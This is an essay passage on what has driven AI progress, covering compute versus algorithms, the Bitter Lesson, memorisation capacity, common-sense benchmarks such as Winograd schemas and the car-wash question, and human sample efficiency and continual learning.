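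AlphaZero's chess search resembled the selective play McCarthy wanted in that it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. It still did far more arithmetic than Stockfish, because each position took over a billion multiplications. At their rated speed, the four chips it played on could do nearly 4 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, about four times Moravec's estimate for the brain.

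Whether Go supports McCarthy's view or Moravec's depends on whether we count the compute used to run a program or to train it. Without any search, the largest AlphaGo Zero network played almost as well as the program that beat Fan Hui. Each move takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. At a million a second, the PDP-10 in McCarthy's laboratory would have needed nearly five hours per move, plus some way to store the network's 47 million numbers. A computer of the 1970s could therefore have played Go at a professional level, though a game would have lasted weeks.

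The PDP-10 could never have learned to do so, because training that network took 29 million games, with 1,600 positions evaluated for each move. At 200 moves a game, the PDP-10 would have needed about five billion years. McCarthy was right that a method was missing, and his belief that existing computers were fast enough holds up fairly well for playing the game. But finding the method, or at least this one, depended on vastly faster machines, as Moravec argued. Nobody has written down the human mechanism that McCarthy described. DeepMind's engineers understood how to train a network to judge positions, which is different from understanding how it judges them.

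### A 1989 network with modern methods

Learning also changed computer vision, and here one experiment separates the ingredients unusually well. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from envelopes. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and asked how much better he could have done in 1989 with modern knowledge. The original images were lost, so he made similar ones from a larger collection. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then changed one thing after another:

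| Version | Training images | Mistakes (of 2,007) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| New measure of error during training | 7,291 | 87 |
| Also a newer training algorithm | 7,291 | 72 |
| Also copies of images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| Also random switching-off of units, and simpler units | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| Modern methods with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

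Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the mistakes, and more data alone removed about a third. The network had the same number of adjustable connections throughout, so a researcher who knew the better methods could have used them in 1989, although training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. Shifting the images, which brought the largest single drop in mistakes, is also partly knowledge, since it trains the network to treat a digit as the same digit when it moves slightly.

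Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He thought further gains would need a larger network, and that if he had been working in 1989, he would soon have wanted a bigger computer. The training run, which originally took three days, took 90 seconds on his laptop.

The small network was already useful for reading digits. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But the same approach did badly on larger and more complex images, and most researchers lost interest in neural networks again.

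### Why the 2012 ImageNet result needed all three

Interest in neural networks returned because of an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues gathered from the internet and paid tens of thousands of online workers to label. Programs learned from 1.2 million of these photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network later called AlexNet. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

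AlexNet's rivals had the same photographs and could have bought the same hardware, two graphics cards for video games, but they relied mainly on image features that people had designed. So data and speed were not enough without the method. AlexNet built on LeCun's design but added simpler units, which learned several times faster, and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Its designers found that without dropout the network memorised its training photographs too closely.

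The method also needed faster hardware and more data. AlexNet trained for five or six days, but the same run would have taken roughly 60,000 years at the speed of the workstation that trained LeCun's 1989 network. AlexNet also had 60 million adjustable connections, compared with fewer than 10,000 in LeCun's network, so with only a few thousand labelled photographs it would have memorised them and learned little that applied to new ones.

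The contributions of hardware and algorithms are easier to measure after 2012. Epoch AI, a research group, compared about a hundred vision models on ImageNet and attributed roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to data. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute every nine months, although the plausible range was four to 25 months. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI had found that later methods could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Epoch AI noted that such figures depend on the chosen level of performance. An early model can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might never reach a hard one, so the estimated pace of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold.

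### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), using examples from chess, Go, speech and vision, that general methods that make use of growing computing power work best in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers build their own knowledge into a program because it helps during a typical project. Later that knowledge gets in the way, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the program as computing gets cheaper. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers prefer programs that work the way they think their own minds work.

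Go fits this pattern best. AlphaGo learned from human games, and a successor that used none of them beat it. Vision fits too, since AlexNet learned its own features and beat systems that used features designed by people. Even the chess engine Stockfish, which for years relied on hand-written rules to judge positions, adopted a neural network in version 12.

Sutton's account of chess is less convincing. He attributed Deep Blue's victory to massive, deep search, but its builders had also given it thousands of pieces of chess knowledge. His example of the 1970s speech-recognition competition also supports his argument less clearly than he suggested. The most successful entry, Harpy, searched a network of possible sentences built from hand-written rules of grammar and pronunciation. Purely statistical systems took over later.

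The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions a review of 20 years of computer vision papers that found strong adherence to Sutton's principles. That shows what researchers chose to work on, which may reflect fashion. The article also describes a more direct test in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. General techniques for keeping training stable did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. This supports Sutton's preference for general methods, though the general techniques were still new algorithms.

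The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that networks like AlexNet contain an important piece of human knowledge. They use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image, because an object can appear anywhere. He thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need vastly more computation. People also have to choose the network's structure and how it trains. In his view, researchers had moved the human ingenuity elsewhere and then overlooked it.

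Sutton had already accepted convolution as one of the few things worth building in. Later work partly supports both Brooks and Sutton. In 2020 researchers at Google tested the Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and has very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, and slightly better when trained on 300 million. Karpathy tried a tiny version on his 7,291 digits and could not match the convolutional network. These results support Brooks's argument that built-in structure is valuable when data and compute are scarce, though data can replace much of that structure when both are plentiful, as Sutton argued.

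Brooks also thought the approach was becoming too expensive to continue, because chips were improving more slowly and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, over a hundred times as much as a brain. He was right about the inefficiency, but developers kept increasing training compute in the years that followed by spending more money and using more chips.

His objection about labels has held up better. He argued that people build in knowledge when they label millions of photographs, just as they do when they write rules. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022) considered learning from labelled data effectively solved for tasks that people do by thinking, provided that there is enough high-quality data. AlphaZero needed no labels because the rules of a game determine who won. Photographs come with no such result, so people had to label 1.2 million of them by hand for ImageNet.

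## Did learning from text supply the missing knowledge?

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of writing. This text needs no labels, unlike ImageNet's photographs, because the word that comes next is the correct answer. Language models are a second test of the view that programs knew too little. The first was Cyc, whose rules people entered by hand, whereas a language model gets its knowledge from text.

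### How predicting words makes a network store facts

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied what this does with biographies of invented people, whose details a network could not guess. Training on the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" goes roughly like this:

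1. The network reads as far as "born on" and gives a probability to each possible continuation.
2. The training program looks up the probability of the date that actually follows and works out a penalty, −log₂(probability). A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits, and certainty costs nothing.
3. The network soon picks up that a date follows "born on". These biographies have 67,200 possible dates, all equally likely, so the penalty stays at about 16 bits.
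4. No other pattern in the text helps. The penalty can fall further only if the parameters change so that this name leads to this date. Each time the fact comes up, the training algorithm moves them slightly in that direction, until the penalty is close to zero.

The same thing happens with real text wherever grammar and general patterns cannot predict part of a sentence, such as the year a club was founded. Besides memorising such sentences, a well-trained network could answer a question about Anya's birthday, and with some further training it could compare two people's birthdays.

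### Counting the bits

Each invented person takes about 50 bits to describe, including the name, so the largest set, with 20 million people, contains about a billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of many sizes on such sets and found that the networks could store at most about two bits per parameter. To reach that limit, a network had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times. When trained on each fact 100 times, it stored about one bit per parameter.

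*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead of biographies and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the networks memorised until they were full, then began to replace details of particular passages with general patterns. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in another set-up, so the figure depends on the task and the network.

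The psychologist Thomas Landauer made a comparable estimate for people in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. He subtracted the score people could get by guessing and divided what was left by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, and 10⁹ bits is the storage Turing estimated a machine would need to play the imitation game.

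Landauer's method also works for single pictures. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* describes an experiment in which adults picked out the picture they had seen before 93% of the time. By Landauer's formula, that accuracy requires about 13.8 bits per picture, far less than a computer needs to store one.

The largest open model tested in Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bits per parameter, it could store 3.2 × 10¹² bits, or about 400 gigabytes. The table compares this with two estimates for people, from *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*.

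| What is counted | Bits | Multiple of Landauer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What a person stores in learning a language | 1.2 × 10⁷ | about 0.01 |
| What a person remembers from a lifetime | 10⁹ | 1 |
| Capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 14 |
| Capacity of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters | 3.2 × 10¹² | 3,200 |
| Upper limit for the brain (10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 500,000 |

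By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, even the 7-billion-parameter model has room for all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

The figures for models are capacities, and models store less in real training. In one experiment, networks stored only a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times when seven eighths of the training text was useless than when none of it was. With the same reduction, the largest model would store about 8 × 10¹⁰ bits, still 80 times Landauer's figure. Its parameters also have to hold grammar and skills such as arithmetic.

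Landauer's figure is a low estimate of what a person has learned because, as Merkle points out, it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer expressed a similar reservation in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The figure is also accurate only to within a factor of ten.

A count of bits also does not measure how useful the bits are. A telephone directory contains far more bits than a list of everyday truths, such as that animals have heads. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions took 100 bits, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store them all. Large models therefore have plenty of room for common sense, but the count does not show whether they have it.

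### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned pronoun puzzles like Lenat's into a test of common sense. In his best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

He called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published the first one in 1972. A program sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A shortcut such as always choosing the nearest noun is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve from words that often occur together. For example, they excluded "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

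At a 2016 Winograd schema contest, no program did much better than chance. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that a language model with extra training on similar sentences reached 72.5% accuracy in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November. Neither relied on a hand-written knowledge base like Cyc, so Lenat's 1995 prediction that language programs would probably need one was wrong, at least for this part of the problem.

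Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's developers, concluded that passing it did not show common sense. Warnings about this came before any machine had passed, when such a conclusion is harder to dismiss as hindsight. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for this one kind of puzzle and learn nothing about understanding. The schemas also covered little of what people know. Few involved crafts such as knitting, where a person must judge how stiff needles and flexible yarn will behave together.

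Models may also have scored higher by copying from their training text. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public collection of training text contains 58% of the original schemas. A larger successor, WinoGrande, has 44,000 sentences, and its designers kept the test answers private. People score 94% on it, while the best model scored 79% in 2019 and GPT-4 later reached 87.5%.

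Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande sentences so that the missing word came at the end. Every model they tested did worse, and the accuracy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70%. They found little sign that memorised answers explained the difference. But they had to change how they determined which answer each model chose, which may account for some of the drop. The models were also well behind the best of the time.

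### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a simpler question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? Most language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, treat the answer "drive" as weak evidence of common sense too, because a model may simply tend to recommend driving.

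Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 scenarios in two versions each, one with a hidden obstacle and one without. For example, somebody has to move a couch in one version and a lamp in the other, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. A model's score is the share of versions with an obstacle where it takes the obstacle into account, minus the share of versions without one where it acts as if there were an obstacle.

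Claude Opus 4.6 allowed for every real obstacle, but also for 18% of the obstacles that weren't there, so it scored 82 points. GPT-5.4 scored 61 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 88. Human raters scored 87, higher than nine of the ten models, but the comparison favors them because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

Li and colleagues found a clue to the cause in seven open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the trip to the car wash with a trip for coffee. For both trips, the models' preference for walking fell with distance along a similarly shaped curve. The need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving, when it should have ruled out walking at any distance. The six models that failed the original question switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three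 kilometres.

The models had the relevant knowledge, at least in a form they could use to answer other questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to encourage calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake 55% of the time. Another model, GLM-5.1, noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway in 44% of cases. When Wu and colleagues asked about the same facts without the distracting task, models that had failed could often state what was wrong.

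These failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had made a strong model fail. They also found that adding a short instruction helped a great deal. But Li and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and instruction, and only one improved the score on paired scenarios. An instruction can make a model more suspicious without making it better at telling real obstacles from imaginary ones. Both groups tested models from spring 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

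### A small core without the facts

A large model can store thousands of times as much as a person remembers, yet it may still tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Such mistakes might suggest that knowledge isn't the bottleneck. Karpathy, who had rebuilt the 1989 digit network, went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He said that training on internet text has two separate effects, filling the network with facts and building general methods for solving problems. He thought the facts were probably holding models back.

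His example came from a chatbot program he had just written, which included his own routine to synchronize the eight graphics chips it ran on. The coding models he tried kept recommending the standard component instead, because nearly all the code they had learned from used it.

Karpathy proposed that researchers look for a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the problem-solving methods, loses most of the facts and looks up whatever else it needs. He had earlier suggested a size of a few billion parameters, according to *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. In a 2024 post that Simon Willison quotes, he explained that examples of good thinking are "entangled" with facts in the training text, so developers need large models to help rewrite that text before they can build the core.

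Bojie Li's results support the idea that models' skills can improve without an increase in their factual knowledge. He tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from the famous to the very obscure. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. Yet on standard tests of general ability, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters could match a 2023 model with 70 billion. Developers had evidently learned to fit the same skills, but not the same amount of factual knowledge, into far fewer parameters.

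That makes a small core plausible, but it does not show that forgetting facts would improve a model. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the claim that knowledge gets in the way. He thought a version of himself with the same intelligence but much less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb", and gave young people as an example. Looking things up does not fully solve this. A model that has overlooked the car has no reason to search for information about it, so the core would have to keep a lot of common sense.

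### Which knowledge do models lack?

The argument from quantity is incomplete, because a model can have far more facts than a person and still lack the ones a job requires, including some that nobody has written down. People learn to knit or ride a bicycle mostly by doing it, and robots also have too little recorded experience to learn from. For such tasks, missing knowledge is still a good explanation for the gap between machines and people.

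Other knowledge is written down but private, or too rare for a model to retain. Even the model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers had been cited 10 to 50 times. Office work depends on much more obscure facts, such as which customer always pays late. Karpathy's chatbot program can also count as an example. He blamed the models' memory of other people's code, but his code was also new to them.

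A user can supply such facts by including documents in the prompt. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its prompt to working memory. He said a model answers questions about a book much better when the prompt includes the chapter. Adding documents helps only if somebody has written the facts down and knows which ones matter.

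The car wash case is different because the model has the fact but does not use it. Whether this counts as missing knowledge depends on the definition. Newell defines knowledge by how an agent acts, so by his definition a model that recommends walking does not know that the car has to be there, even if it says so when asked directly. If knowledge means stored information, the fault is in the method that retrieves and applies it. More text about car washes might fix this one question, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the general remedy is a better method.

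### A discovery that was not in the text

In 2026 AI systems made major discoveries in mathematics, including one about a calculation that neural networks perform constantly. Before then, people also complained that models had read everything and discovered nothing. This seemed to be evidence against the view that machines lacked knowledge, because Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected a program that knew enough to make discoveries.

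The ordinary method of multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. On 24 November it released a second proof, that no method has a lower exponent. For tables with a million rows and columns, an exponent of 9/4 means about 3 × 10¹³ operations instead of the ordinary method's 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors.

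Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the first result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents a version of the method for other researchers. OpenAI also put the final result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Maier, that result makes no difference to practical computing because it concerns how the work grows for extremely large tables.

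The system could not have copied this answer from its training text, because the best published method was slower and many experts expected a different value. But it did draw on published mathematics, since the first proof uses facts about multiplying polynomials and a theory that Strassen developed. So a system trained on text can combine what it has learned into something new and important, which AM and Eurisko never did.

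Mathematics is unusually well suited to systems that learn from text, because most of what a mathematician needs to know is in print and a computer can check a formal proof. Much of what you need to know to plan how to move a couch isn't written down, and a computer can't check the plan the way it checks a proof.

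## Do people have a better way of learning?

Language models now hold more facts than any person, but they needed far more text to learn them. Many researchers think that people learn by a better method, which nobody has yet turned into a program. This is the current form of McCarthy's view that the missing ingredient was ideas. It rests partly on people's greater sample efficiency, meaning that they learn more from a given amount of data. It also rests on their capacity for continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge without losing what they already knew. People do this all their lives, while developers usually train a language model and then freeze its parameters.

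A child hears about two to seven million words a year, so fewer than 100 million by age 13. The leading American laboratories do not publish how much text they use, but Alibaba trained Qwen3, its 2025 family of open models, on 36 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as the child hears. For an adult who has also read a thousand long books, the ratio is about 135,000.

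Language models and children learn different things. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and most academic subjects, while a 13-year-old usually speaks one or two languages and could not pass an exam in medicine. A model that only had to learn what a child knows might need much less text.

### How much does a child see?

Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading network of 1989 and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, objects that a count of words leaves out most of a child's data. In talks since 2024 he has made a calculation along these lines:

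1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and each carries roughly one byte a second.
3. The child has therefore received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes.
4. A language model that reads 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, receives 9 × 10¹³ bytes.

By this count, the child has had slightly more data than the model. LeCun first assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre, which gave the child fifty times as much data as the models of early 2024, so the answer depends heavily on a guess about how much data each fibre carries. He concludes that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence from text alone and should learn from video.

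Counting bytes overstates how much a child can learn by looking, because one moment's view is nearly the same as the next. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a network of the kind LeCun favours, on over a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. Such networks still did much worse than people on tests of intuitive physics, such as noticing that an object has impossibly vanished behind a screen.

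Perhaps internet video is the wrong kind of video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports a test using SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. A network trained on these recordings did not do significantly better at intuitive physics. The test used very little video by the field's standards, so a child's whole visual experience might still be enough. But a child also pushes, drops and chews things, and a network cannot try anything itself when it learns from recordings.

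### What could evolution have passed on?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts with random parameters. Perhaps we should compare the model's training with evolution and childhood combined.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated in 2019 that the human genome is too small for evolution to have passed on a full list of the brain's connections. The genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes, some of which are needed for the rest of the body. Zador assumed that each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons has 1,000 connections. It takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so the full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

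Zador thought that the genome contains compact rules for wiring the brain, and that these rules give animals many innate abilities, such as a colt's ability to stand within hours of birth. He did not conclude that people learn nearly everything after birth. Evolution may well have given children a good start, including expectations about objects and other people.

But what children inherit cannot be a large store of facts. At an estimated two bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can hold about 500 times as much information as the genome. Whatever children inherit in place of trillions of words must fit into less than a gigabyte, which suits a method of learning much better than a store of facts. So the appeal to evolution, usually made to defend current methods, gives some support to the view that a better algorithm exists. It doesn't show how soon anyone will find it,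 since evolution went through an enormous amount of trial and error.

### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM competition has asked researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the text the organisers supply: 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories, 22 million of film subtitles, and smaller amounts of simple encyclopaedia articles and conversation. Much of the scoring compares probabilities; for example, a model should give "The dogs bark" a higher probability than "The dogs barks".

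The gap almost disappears on this kind of test. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words, including Llama 2, which had about 15,000 times as much training text. The small models did best on grammar, but Llama 2 still did better on tests closer to reading comprehension. Gul and colleagues note that models of this size have trouble learning a new task from examples in the prompt, which larger models do routinely.

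The early winners made up for scarce data partly with repetition. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong relationship between the compute that entrants used and their scores. Some entrants trained on the same text hundreds of times, which no child experiences, so the organisers now limit entries to about ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that compute and scores were no longer completely correlated, and that some entries beat the best methods of earlier years. Better methods therefore account for part of the gain.

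Entrants could also imitate childhood more closely by adding pictures or interaction with a second model. None of the models that learned through interaction beat the best text-only entries, and none of those trained with pictures beat the organisers' baseline. Few teams tried either approach, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that pictures and conversation explain why children learn so efficiently.

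In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of head-camera video from a single child, with about 37,500 utterances. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67%. The network trained on the child's recordings came close with about 10,000 times fewer examples, though the test covered only 22 common words and used frames from the same recordings.

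*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends the result to all three SAYCam children, using automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data. A network could learn words from each child's recordings. In *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), a small model trained on 478 hours of recordings from the same children did better than GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, on some tasks adapted from tests for infants.

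These experiments show that ordinary networks can learn the names of things from very little data. They are less informative about how children do it, because parents rarely name a thing while their child is looking at it. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) used 325 hours of recordings with speech from the families of 19 children, and found that such matches between word and object were much rarer than in the captioned pictures that machines learn from.

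### Can more compute replace data?

Developers could also use their growing supply of compute to get more from the text they have. The obvious way is to train a larger network on the same text many times, but the network eventually memorises that text and gets worse at predicting new text.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a way round this, tested on 200 million tokens. The researchers penalised large parameters about 30 times more heavily than usual, which discourages memorising. They then made the networks bigger, trained several of them separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute this would match the ordinary method trained on about five times as much data. When they gave an existing model extra training on mathematics, the method cut the data needed by a factor of 17.5. One smaller network trained to imitate the whole group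 kept most of the gain, so users would not have to run them all.

If a fivefold saving carried over to Qwen3, the ratio between model and child would fall from 270,000 to about 52,000. A 17.5-fold saving would reduce it to about 15,000. Nobody has tested the method near that scale, and even the larger saving would leave most of the gap.

Progress has been faster on puzzles. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small Transformer that learned from scratch from only about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of a public set and 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026)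 reports that another small network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on a public ARC-AGI-2 ranking by December 2026. That network had 76 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model's.

Such results show that researchers can still make ordinary networks learn from fewer examples. But Vakde chose ARC partly because every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, which is rarely true outside a benchmark.

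### Why new learning overwrites old

A network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so a change made to learn one thing affects the rest. For example, a network might have two parameters, *a* and *b*, both initially zero. It multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results.

1. The first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Training raises both parameters equally, to *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.
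2. The second task is to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only *a* affects this answer, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* alone.
3. The network now does the second task perfectly, but on the first it answers 3 + 1 = 4.

The values *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would have been right for both tasks. Training on a mixture of the two tasks finds these values, but training on the second alone does not, because nothing in its data penalises mistakes on the first. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, and developers normally avoid it by mixing a lot of material in one long training run.

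*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the remedies into three groups: repeating old examples during new training, penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, and adding new parts to the network for new tasks. Repetition works well but requires the old data, which people who adapt someone else's model often don't have.

A language model has a set of parameters for each token, which it uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. Training on new text moves these parameters even for tokens the text rarely contains, and *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, October 2026) found that this caused much of the forgetting in language models. The remedy is a one-line change to the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each parameter.

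The change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and did not make the new learning worse. Training was unstable in the eighth. When Han and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Korean, combining the change with repeated old text removed 80% of the forgetting. These are large gains for such a small change, but the remaining forgetting would add up in a system that learned something new every week.

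Another approach changes what the model imitates. Early in 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model answer with the help of a demonstration, then train itself to give similar answers without the demonstration. Because these answers were in the model's own style, learning from them required smaller changes to its parameters. The model learned several skills in sequence and forgot much less than with ordinary training on demonstrations.

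### How far does a long context help?

A model can also learn from its context (the text it can take into account at one time) without any change to its parameters. What it learns this way lasts only until the conversation ends, but one mention of a fact is often enough, whereas training may need hundreds.

A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or some 50 hours of steady reading. That is enough for one project but not for a career. In the standard design, the network compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Developers therefore have models summarise their work and continue from the summary, but the summary leaves out details that may matter later.

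*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares such methods in settings where new subjects appear and facts go out of date. Compressing the context made models more efficient but did little to help them learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning, which changed the models' parameters as they worked, adapted best to new facts, though it was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for ideas about AI safety at the Astera Institute, made a more general argument in a 2026 essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. AlphaZero became a strong player by changing its parameters over millions of games. A language model with frozen parameters could learn to imitate AlphaZero at some stage of that process. To improve further, it would have to do the equivalent of AlphaZero's training within its context, and Byrnes does not think that learning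 to imitate human text teaches a model to do this. His argument is strongest for skills that take people years to acquire, and weaker for a task whose rules fit on a page.

### Who expects to need a new method?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-designed AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone defining a score to maximise. He allowed that evolution might explain people's skill at seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He took this as a sign that people have a better general way of learning. He guessed that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. He later added that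 scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

On the same podcast two months earlier, Sutton had argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas animals learn from what happens when they act. In his view, a model without goals cannot check whether its answer was right. He wanted systems that learn continually from experience and need no separate training phase. Some people had cited his *Bitter Lesson* in favour of language models, but he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as learning had overtaken hand-written rules.

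LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. The company builds world models, networks that predict roughly what will happen next, including the effects of an action, without predicting every pixel of an image. Byrnes expects the decisive idea to come from the brain. In 2025 he argued that the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, and pointed out that people invented language, science and industry with nobody to imitate. He expects that algorithm, once researchers find it, to need far less compute than today's models.

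Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so by his definition a long list of skills is not enough to show intelligence. His company, Ndea, combines neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report he co-wrote, concludes that the reasoning of current models still depends on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation he co-founded to run the puzzle competitions, held that human-level AI still needed new ideas.

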